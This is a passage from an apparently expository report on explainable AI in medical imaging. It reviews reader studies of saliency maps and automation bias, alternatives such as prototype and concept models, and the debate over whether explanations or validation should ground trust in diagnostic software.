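| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed to wrong advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice shown first in 41.7% of readings without maps and 20.0% with maps. The most experienced did so in 30.0% of readings without maps, and with maps they still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

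The maps always came in the last session, so learning may account for some of the improvement. Each radiologist had already received 60 wrong recommendations in the second session. Nobody told them these were wrong, but specialists might well notice that the software was often off by one category and start to trust it less. They would still remember this after a month's break. A comparison group that saw advice without maps in both the second and third sessions would have shown how much warier radiologists became without them.

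The maps may also have revealed that the advice had been altered. Suppose the model rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers changed the recommendation to "probably benign". If the map still came from the unaltered model, it would show a strong patch of color over the mass, and a radiologist could notice the mismatch and distrust the advice. When a model really does underrate a cancer, its map is less likely to contradict its recommendation, because both come from the same faulty calculation. The mismatch would be less noticeable if the software scaled every map to its own maximum.

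The adjusted results suggest a smaller effect than the raw counts do. The odds of following wrong advice with maps were 0.38 times the odds without them in the raw counts, and 0.56 times in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. Accuracy on mammograms with unaltered advice rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with advice and maps, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the advice.

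The study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so it provides little evidence about how experience changes the effect. It provides stronger evidence that specialists follow wrong advice than that saliency maps halve the problem.

### Good and poor explanations

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which doctors and medical students liked saliency maps least, has a stronger design. Participants saw four displays (map, text, both or neither) in random order and with different films, and all four used the same classifier. The maps were real Grad-CAM maps from a 7-by-7 grid, and the researchers chose the films so that the AI was right on 70% of them.

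Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained, which is not a measure of faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half and named each pairing of a half with correct or incorrect advice.

| | Poorer explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: may expose the error | Misleading: may make the error convincing |
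| AI right | Confusing: may cast doubt on good advice | Convincing: may support good advice |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists had rated the explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI.

In the misleading and confusing cases, participants were 4.9% less accurate with a saliency map than with no explanation. In the revealing and convincing cases, they did best with a map and text together, with accuracy 6.3% higher than with no explanation and 4.5% higher than with a map alone. The difference between these two figures implies that a map alone improved accuracy by only about 1.8%. The evidence that a mismatched map does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that a well-matched map helps by itself.

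Text made participants more likely to agree with the AI. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. This caused overreliance when the AI was wrong, but it helped when the AI was right and its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6% more accurate with text than with a map.

A physician can't sort cases this way without knowing whether the AI is right. But a hospital can collect films with known answers and have radiologists rate the maps without seeing the AI's advice. If maps for wrong advice look as good as maps for right advice, physicians will have little chance of using them to catch errors. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations for wrong advice generally contained much less correct information, but that may not hold for another product.

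### A model with a built-in bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether maps help clinicians recognize a model that makes systematic errors. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to *The Hospitalist*, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

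Each clinician assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. According to Healthcare Dive, a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

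The maps revealed the problem by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a clinician with one patient's map has to realize that bone density is a strange basis for diagnosing pneumonia, then decide to reject the prediction because of it.

The result doesn't rule out an effect from the maps, but even if the 2.3 points were real, clinicians would have been much better off without the biased model.

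### Expert marks and inexperienced readers

Some experiments use radiologists' marks instead of saliency maps. In one experiment, 220 American physicians, most of them residents, each read eight chest radiographs with advice from imaginary software. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the important area, while others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's film. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

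When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example images. Much of the boxes' advantage came from findings that are easy to overlook, such as rib fractures, where accuracy was 64% with boxes and 46% with examples. For pneumothorax, accuracy was 97% with both. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

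Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. This saves time when the advice is right, but physicians may check it less when it is wrong. The experiment had no condition with advice alone, so it can't show whether the boxes helped or the example images did harm. The boxes were well placed, but real saliency maps often miss the lesion or cover a much larger area, so their benefit would probably be smaller.

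In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared advice with and without a mark on the X-ray, but all the advice was correct. The marks raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians who are not radiologists benefit most from the marks. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. They did not directly test whether the effect of the marks depended on expertise, and their analysis covered only six films. The marks also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest film, so the difficulty of the film may matter as much as the physician's specialty.

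Less experienced readers are easier to mislead, at least in some studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with mammograms, misleading risk estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers but did not affect residents who had completed training in breast imaging.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants judged each X-ray, judged it again after seeing a heat map, and then received the AI's diagnosis. Recording their decision at each step showed when they changed their minds. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed disease.

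The design has a weakness, because the researchers asked participants directly whether the map had changed their minds. That question may prompt people to reconsider more often than they would at work.

### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

A display also affects how physicians treat the parts of an image it does not mark. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues studied this with 10 mammography readers and 60 cases, as AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The readers first worked without AI, then six weeks later used a commercial product that outlined and scored suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

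The product had left 14 of the cancers unmarked. Readers found a median of 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. Practice is unlikely to explain the fall, because it should have improved the second reading.

Surprisingly, the ten readers did better with AI on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. Readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second session, which would explain both fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Automation bias may well have made them more reluctant to flag cancers the AI had not marked, but the fixed order of the sessions makes it hard to rule out other causes.

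The eye-tracking results are less striking than the drop in sensitivity. On the unmarked cancers, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie links the shorter pauses to the missed cancers, but the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links them to false alarms. Either way, 0.02 seconds is too small a difference to explain why readers missed so many cancers.

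Individual readers can react differently. On 12 films in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the software missed a nodule and drew no boxes. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. This radiologist agreed with the software on 94.6% of all films. The other two radiologists found one or two more nodules in the session with boxes. Averaging the three radiologists' results would have hidden how serious the first one's drop was.

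Chen and colleagues suggest that vendors should set their products to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They add that this should not mean more marks, because extra marks take time. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. These aims may conflict, because a product that marks areas more readily will usually add false marks. Inexperienced readers may also find false marks harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers assessed brain scans with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

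These products drew boxes or outlines, but a saliency map could have the same effect. A threshold that removes weak colors makes more of the image look safe.

### Why the results differ

The studies compare different things and produce wrong advice in different ways.

| Study | Comparison | Source of wrong advice | Result when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nady and colleagues | No map, then map | Model's own rare errors | Not reported |
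| Pesapane and colleagues | Advice alone, then advice and map | Researchers changed the category | Radiologists followed it about half as often with maps |
| Kayser and colleagues | Advice alone, map, text, or both | Model's own errors | Depended on the quality of the explanation |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Prediction with or without map | Biased model | No significant benefit from maps |
| Experiment with 220 physicians | Box or example image | Radiologists wrote it | No clear difference |
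| Gaube and colleagues | Advice with or without mark | None | Not tested |

A map can help a physician reject wrong advice only if the map looks wrong to that physician. In the Milan study, the maps may have contradicted the altered advice, and the readers were specialists who could recognize a contradiction. Jabbour and colleagues' maps came from the biased model itself, and the readers were generalists. Kayser and colleagues used both helpful and harmful maps in the same experiment, so the effects largely canceled out in the average.

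When the advice is right, how much a mark on the image helps depends on what the physician finds difficult. It is useful when a thin fracture line is hard to find, but much less so when the physician has already seen a hazy area and has to decide whether it is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. This may be why boxes helped so much with the rib fracture, while SmoothGrad maps gave neurosurgeons reading brain scans almost no benefit beyond the prediction itself.

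### A study for the wrist fracture classifier

The emergency department that plans to use the wrist fracture classifier could test its map on 24 junior physicians and 80 films, including 24 that the classifier got wrong. Each physician reads a film and records a decision, then sees the classifier's output and has 20 seconds to change the decision. The output is the score alone for half the films and the score with the map for the other half. The software shuffles the films for each physician and assigns the maps so that 12 physicians see each film with the map and 12 see it without.

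Each physician's first decision, made without AI, lets the team count how often the output corrects an error and how often it introduces one. The team should also look at each physician's results separately, in case someone follows nearly every suggestion.

This design gives 24 × 12 = 288 readings of wrong advice with the map and 288 without. If physicians follow wrong advice about 35% of the time, the difference between the two conditions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The true margin is wider because readings by the same physician or of the same film are not independent. The study could detect an effect as large as the one in Milan, but it could easily miss a harm of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about seven times as many readings, so a single hospital would probably need to share the work with other hospitals or ask the vendor to pay for a larger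 study.

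## When to choose another kind of explanation

Even a faithful saliency map leaves some questions unanswered. For a classifier that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the map usually highlights the heart, as a radiologist could have predicted. It doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the heart's width, its shape or a pacemaker lead that crosses it. Many displays also don't show whether the highlighted area counted for or against the finding, or how confident the classifier was.

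Location is just as unhelpful in diffuse lung disease. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), fluid leaks into both lungs, but heart failure can also fill them with fluid, so a saliency map that highlights both lungs fits either diagnosis.

### Outlines and measurements

For an enlarged heart, the simplest alternative to a saliency map is to measure the heart. A segmentation model, which learns from experts' outlines, can outline the heart and chest on a new film. If the heart is 16 cm wide and the chest 29 cm, the ratio is 0.55, above the usual adult limit of 0.5. A radiologist can check both widths in seconds. But the measurement explains the software's result only if the software uses it to produce that result. If a separate classifier produces the score, the outline doesn't show what drove it.

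Measurements from outlines can be accurate. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports an error in head circumference of 1.81 mm when a model was given a box around the fetal head on 201 ultrasound images, and 2.49 mm when it was given a single point. Human observers typically differ by 3 to 5 mm.

The main cost is the training data. *MammoDiff*, a mammography study, notes that boxes and outlines drawn by experts are expensive. The main failure is a missed lesion. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes a system for breast tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers. Its detector found 76% of lesions, or 80% after a radiologist corrected errors in the reference annotations. A second network then classified the detected lesions as benign or cancerous, so a lesion the detector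 missed would get neither a box nor a diagnosis.

### Calibrated uncertainty

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the films with a score of 0.8 show the disease. Developers can adjust the scores using films with known answers, but the adjustment may not work at another hospital.

Even a calibrated score doesn't show how reliable one prediction is. A deep ensemble addresses this by comparing several networks that developers have trained separately. Suppose five networks score two films:

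| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Film B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The averages are equal, but the networks give different scores for film B, so the hospital could send it for an immediate expert reading. Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the score varies.

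According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, both methods mainly detect images unlike the training data. Detecting ambiguity in the image itself, such as a line too faint for anyone to read, usually requires a model designed to do so. Both methods can also fail without warning; for example, five networks trained on the same films may all learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

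Clinicians may find a display of uncertainty more useful than a saliency map, though uncertainty doesn't explain a prediction. Neurosurgeons in a study by Khan and colleagues ranked both certainty displays significantly above plain outlines. The saliency map also ranked above plain outlines, but the difference was not significant.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Software can search an archive for past cases that resemble a new one and show their confirmed diagnoses. But if the developer adds this search to a finished classifier, the retrieved cases may not have influenced its answer. A prototype network makes the comparison part of the prediction.

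Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built such a network for masses on mammograms. They argue that the margin of a mass is what matters and that its location explains little, just as highlighting a vase doesn't explain why someone thinks it is Roman. A sharp, circumscribed margin suggests a benign mass, while a spiculated margin, with thin lines radiating outward, suggests cancer.

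The network first converts the image around the mass to a grid of 14 by 14 cells. It compares each cell with 11 prototypes, which are small pieces of training images that show circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated margins:

similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here d is the squared distance between the cell's internal values and the prototype's, and ε is a small constant. The network averages the nine most similar cells for each prototype and combines the results into a score for each type of margin. A last formula uses only these three scores:

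M = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The software converts M to a probability of cancer by applying the logistic function to (M − 155)/100. A radiologist can see what counted for and against cancer. For example, raising the spiculated score by 10 adds 60 to M, which multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8.

An early version relied on tissue outside the relevant areas. A radiologist then marked the important parts of the margin on 30 images, and the researchers changed the training to penalize prototypes that responded elsewhere.

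| | IAIA-BL | Ordinary network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type, area under the curve | 0.951 | 0.947 | Not tested |
| Cancer, area under the curve | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Share of the most highly marked area inside the lesion | 0.94 | 0.45, with Grad-CAM | Not tested |

The network matched the ordinary one on margins and did slightly worse on cancer, but with fewer than 80 test images, the cancer result could be due to chance. The advantage in the last row comes partly from the training, which penalized marks outside the lesion. The researchers also left out masses with obscured or microlobulated (finely scalloped) margins, which made up 620 of the 1,136 in their data, so a hospital would need another way to handle those.

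Prototypes can fail because the network measures similarity differently from the way a person judges it. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues misled a prototype network's explanations with specially designed noise and even with ordinary JPEG compression. In the tomosynthesis study, which also used prototypes, a radiologist found that the explanations did not match the signs radiologists learn to recognize.

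Few researchers check for these failures. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 medical imaging studies in detail. Of the 26 that offered explanations based on image parts or whole cases, only four tested faithfulness. It recommends removing the highlighted region to see whether the similarity to the prototype falls, then removing the prototype to see whether the prediction changes, but none of the studies did both.

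Prototypes may also fail to improve decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with its prototype explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Their confidence rose anyway. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians could have improved most by following its estimates more closely, but the explanations did not significantly increase their reliance on it.

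### Concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates signs that clinicians can name, then bases its diagnosis on those estimates alone. A model for ARDS might estimate whether both lungs are hazy and whether the patient has heart failure, a concept used in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). If the model wrongly estimates that the patient has heart failure, a physician can correct that estimate and see how the diagnosis changes.

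Developers usually need training images labeled for every concept, and the list of concepts may leave out something important. Networks can compensate for a poor list through leakage, in which concept scores carry hidden information. For example, a score for "haze in both lungs" might be 0.91 on portable films and 0.97 on others. A physician would read both as "yes", but the next stage could use the difference to recognize portable films.

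*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that correcting a concept may then change the output for reasons unrelated to its clinical meaning. One way to measure leakage is

leakage = I(estimated concept; diagnosis) − I(true concept; diagnosis)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. A positive result means the estimates reveal more about the diagnosis than the true concepts do. A negative result means the model learned the concept poorly.

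TCAV, the method that made people most wary of a faulty dog classifier, can test whether an existing network's output is sensitive to a concept such as spiculation. The tester collects images with and without spiculation and finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. If a small step in that direction raises the cancer score for 85 of 100 masses, the result is 0.85. This result describes the model's behavior over many images, so it can't explain one patient's cancer score.

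### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what would have changed the classifier's output. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, defines it as an artificial image with minimal, realistic and meaningful changes that lead the classifier to assign it to another class. For a chest X-ray flagged for cardiomegaly, a generative model might shrink the heart until the classifier returns "normal". If the model removes the pacemaker instead and leaves the heart the same size, the classifier is probably using the pacemaker as a shortcut. A saliency map might have highlighted the same part of the chest in both cases.

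The developers have to train or adapt an image generator, and it may change more of the image than they intended. If the heart shrinks and the lungs also become clearer, nobody can tell which change mattered without testing each one separately. Several different changes might also reverse the model's answer, so one image gives only part of the explanation.

Researchers can check whether other classifiers respond to the same changes. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* did this for a genetic feature of tumors, and the predictions of three other classifiers shifted in the intended direction. This suggests that the changes were not just noise that fooled one network, although classifiers that rely on the same shortcut would also agree.

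Patients could easily misunderstand these images. A counterfactual with a smaller heart shows how the classifier behaves but, as *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, such images do not predict the effect of treatment.

### Written explanations

A vision-language model can name a feature, describe how it supports a diagnosis and mention evidence against that diagnosis, in words that radiologists use. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of advice from GPT-4, now an old model, with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images, either without AI or with one of these formats.

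| Advice | First diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong first diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points, not significant | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Step-by-step reasoning helped most overall, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with it as with a bare diagnosis. The list of five options led them to follow wrong advice much more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so physicians stop looking for other options.

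Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because GPT-4's advice was correct more often in that format. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although it still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The figures for wrong advice come from only four cases for the reasoning and seven for the list. The results are a good reason to be wary of lists, but they don't establish that the reasoning itself made radiologists more accurate.

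They also do not show that the text described how GPT-4 reached its answers. A language model writes an explanation one word at a time, as it does any other text, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculations behind the diagnosis. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia because it recognizes a portable film. It may then write "consolidation in the right lower lobe" because reports of pneumonia often contain that phrase. The patient could even have this consolidation without it having influenced the prediction.

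A model that writes its reasoning before its answer can still use a cue that the reasoning omits, because it has access to the whole image. If the reasoning cites a consolidation, a radiologist can check whether it exists, but to find out whether it affected the answer, a tester has to remove it from the image and see whether the answer changes.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. A perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce everything the model computes, so nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in 10% of cases, the user doesn't know which ones. A hospital would also have to troubleshoot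 both the model and its explanation.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, a belief that leads many developers to accept opaque ones. The evidence is strongest for data in tables, such as age and number of previous arrests, where simple models often match complex ones. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Results from IAIA-BL, an interpretable model that Rudin helped to build, support the argument for classifying the margins of breast masses but leave it open for predicting cancer.

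In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) reply that a transparent model may still be hard to understand. People who look at a decision tree, for instance, tend to assume that the top feature is the most important, which may be wrong. Sokol and Vogt also argue that some explanations made after a model is trained are truthful, though incomplete. For example, if the model's score drops when a tester covers part of the lung, that drop is a fact about the model, even if much else about it remains unknown.

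*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites user studies in which people judged opaque models with added explanations to be explainable. Their judgments are a weaker reply, because people can find an unfaithful explanation clear. The results from Nicolson and colleagues are a more serious challenge, because their explanations came from a model designed to be interpretable and still brought no significant benefit.

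Rudin's argument is convincing when an interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one on the hospital's own images. Developers can then inspect the steps that produced the answer. The hospital still has to test whether those steps help its physicians. If the opaque model finds more cancers, the hospital has to weigh that benefit against the loss of transparency.

### Matching the explanation to the question

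| Question | Explanation to consider | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the image affected the score? | Saliency map | Whether the score changes when those parts change |
| Where is the disease, and how large is it? | Detector or segmentation model | How many lesions it misses on local images |
| How likely is this result to be wrong? | Calibrated score, ensemble | Calibration on local images |
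| Which known cases does this one resemble? | Similar cases, prototype network | Whether radiologists also find them similar, and whether they affected the prediction |
| Did a particular sign count for or against the diagnosis? | Concept bottleneck model | Leakage, and whether the list of concepts is complete |
| Does the model generally respond to a particular sign? | TCAV | Whether the example images differ only in that sign |
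| What would have changed the answer? | Counterfactual image | Unintended changes |
| What findings might support this diagnosis? | Written explanation | Every statement against the image |

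## What a saliency map can and cannot justify in a diagnosis

A saliency map that marks a real pneumothorax may still not be a reason for the diagnosis, because the software may have reacted to something else in the same patch, such as a chest tube. Researchers, ethicists and lawyers disagree about how much a map can help justify a diagnosis, and hospitals have to decide what physicians may cite in a report.

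### The argument for trusting validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single cases are a poor basis for trusting medical AI. They begin by noting that a saliency map shows where the model found its evidence, but not which feature there raised the score.

A saliency map marks a region of the image but doesn't show why that region led to the diagnosis, so the physician has to supply the reason. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which software diagnoses melanoma and marks the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma there will assume that the software used it. If the same area contains a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark,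 the software may have used that instead.

When a saliency map highlights a region, people tend to supply a favorable reason for it, usually the sign they would have relied on themselves. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, the risk is greatest when a map agrees with clinical intuition. A map that looks right therefore reassures the physician whether or not the model used signs of the disease.

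Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that trust should rest on thorough validation, which means measuring the software's errors on films from both the hospital where it was developed and other hospitals. They still see some use for explanations. In a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit models for flaws and bias. On this view, physicians mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from patients unlike theirs.

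The first part of the argument is hard to dispute because it follows from how saliency methods work. The claim about favorable readings does not hold in every case. Some maps are so odd that a reader cannot think of a favorable reason for them, and in the Milan experiment with altered advice, specialists followed wrong recommendations less often when they saw maps.

Validation can show, for example, that 60 of every 100 flags are wrong, but not whether the flag on the screen is one of them. The debate over saliency maps continues because people hope a map could answer that question.

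### Replies in defense of maps

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms of explanations, including the one by Ghassemi and colleagues. They argue that a hospital can have both validation and explanations, but accept that explanations are harder to interpret for images. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a physician can judge whether that makes sense. But a pixel has no meaning by itself, and when a map highlights what looks like a kidney, a physician can't tell from it whether the network recognized a kidney.

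Defenders of saliency maps also argue that researchers often misuse p-values, and that the remedy is better training rather than abandoning significance tests. Training can teach radiologists that red doesn't mean disease, but it can't teach them which feature inside the red patch the model used, because the map doesn't contain that information.

The case for saliency maps is stronger when the map only needs to send someone back to the image. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* suggests that explanations can work as a safety feature by drawing attention to something the user first overlooked. If a physician has missed a faint pleural line, a mark near it may be enough. Once the physician sees the line on the film, it no longer matters why the software marked that spot, and a box from a detector would work just as well.

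Maps can also expose some errors. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the example of a model that predicts a high-risk tumor while the map highlights a tissue fold or a scanner artifact. A pathologist who notices this has good reason to look again and report the case to the vendor. Cinà's team adds that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a clinical trial. Both uses require a map that has passed faithfulness tests.

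Another defense of saliency maps is that they help people contest a decision. Suppose software flags heart failure, and a physician overrides it because the map highlights a pacemaker. The physician then has something specific to show the vendor. Babic and colleagues doubt that this amounts to accountability. As Health Exec reports, they expect an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations, and they call the link between explainability and accountability a possible "red herring". A patient who disputes a missed fracture would usually be helped more by the film and a second radiologist, though the map could still be evidence of what the physician saw at the time.

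Theunissen and Browning (2022) find both sides unsatisfactory and argue for what they call an institutional explanation. This gives physicians reasons to rely on a system in their own setting, such as how its developers tested it, what they assumed and who audits it. For a pneumothorax detector, it might be a page showing how many portable films the hospital tested the software on and how many cases it missed. Physicians could read the page once instead of trying to judge the software's reliability from each overlay.

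### The comparison with drugs

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium treats mood disorders is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs helped. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than verifying it. Preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could therefore harm patients.

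Cinà and colleagues object to the comparison with drugs. They argue that AI software is more like a radiography machine, which only trained specialists may operate because it can fail in ways they have to recognize and control. They add that an unknown mechanism is a gap in knowledge that medicine should try to close.

The objection is sound, but it supports training users more than it supports saliency maps. A radiographer who knows that movement blurs images doesn't need an explanation of each exposure. Similarly, a physician can learn from a test report that a classifier often mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax.

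Drugs and classifiers also differ in how well their results carry over between hospitals. A lithium tablet has the same contents everywhere, but one of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers missed nearly all the edema cases at a new hospital. A vendor can also change the software after a trial. So London's argument holds for classifiers only if someone repeats the validation locally and after updates.

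If trust in software should depend on evidence that it works, hospitals should also ask for evidence that displaying a saliency map improves decisions. Reader studies have given mixed results on whether it does.

How much explanation a tool needs may also depend on who makes the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against opaque software that acts alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A physician who reads the film can support the diagnosis with what the film shows.

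### When a map counts as evidence

A saliency map is evidence for a diagnosis only if maps for correct flags look different from maps for wrong ones. A hospital can measure this. Suppose a pneumothorax detector flags 100 films, of which 40 show the disease. Radiologists who don't know which films those are sort the maps into plausible and implausible. The table shows results for two imaginary products.

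| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible maps among 40 correct flags | 36 | 36 |
| Plausible maps among 60 wrong flags | 54 | 18 |
| Chance of disease before seeing the map | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of disease if the map is plausible | 36/90 = 40% | 36/54 = 67% |
| Chance of disease if the map is implausible | 4/10 = 40% | 4/46 = 9% |

The ratio that matters is

likelihood ratio = share of correct flags with a plausible map / share of wrong flags with a plausible map

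The likelihood ratio of a plausible saliency map is the share of patients with the disease who get such a map, divided by the share of patients without the disease who do. For product A the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a plausible map doesn't change the odds of disease. For product B it is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so a plausible map triples the odds. A physician with one film can't tell the products apart, because both show plausible maps for 90% of the patients who have the disease.

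Product A also shows that an implausible map isn't always a reason to reject a flag. The map may reveal a shortcut worth reporting, but it doesn't change the probability that the patient has a pneumothorax. Chapagai and colleagues' results look more like product A's, although their measure was cruder than a radiologist's judgment.

Few hospitals have figures like these, so it is safest to use the map as a prompt to inspect the image and to cite only what is visible in the image. A phrase such as "heat map positive at the right apex" doesn't belong in the findings, because the next physician can't check it against the anatomy. A report that cites both the map and the software's score may also count the same evidence twice, since both come from the same calculation.

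There is more reason to include the model's score in a report than the saliency map. If the hospital knows how often the model's flags are right, a flag is like a laboratory test result with a known error rate, and it can justify an ultrasound scan even when the physician sees nothing on the film. The map doesn't strengthen this justification, which comes from validating the flags.

The table gives possible wording for an imaginary film that the software flagged for pneumothorax.

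| What the physician sees | What the report could state |
|---|---|
| A pleural line at the marked spot | "Thin pleural line at the right apex with no lung markings beyond it. Small pneumothorax." |
| Nothing at the marked spot after a second look | "No pneumothorax seen. AI software flagged this film. Ultrasound advised if symptoms persist." |
| Only a skin fold at the marked spot | "Skin fold over the right upper chest. No pneumothorax seen." |
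| A pleural line that the map left unmarked | "Thin pleural line at the left apex. Small pneumothorax." |

The first entry would be the same if the physician had found the line without the AI's help, so the AI's part has to be recorded elsewhere.

Legal scholars take a similar view of what a physician should be able to defend. In *Explaining decisions without explainability*, McCradden and Stedman (2024) discuss accountability when the software can't explain itself. According to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024), they argue that a good clinical decision must advance the goals of care and be legally defensible. They consider it problematic at present to require an explanation of every prediction.

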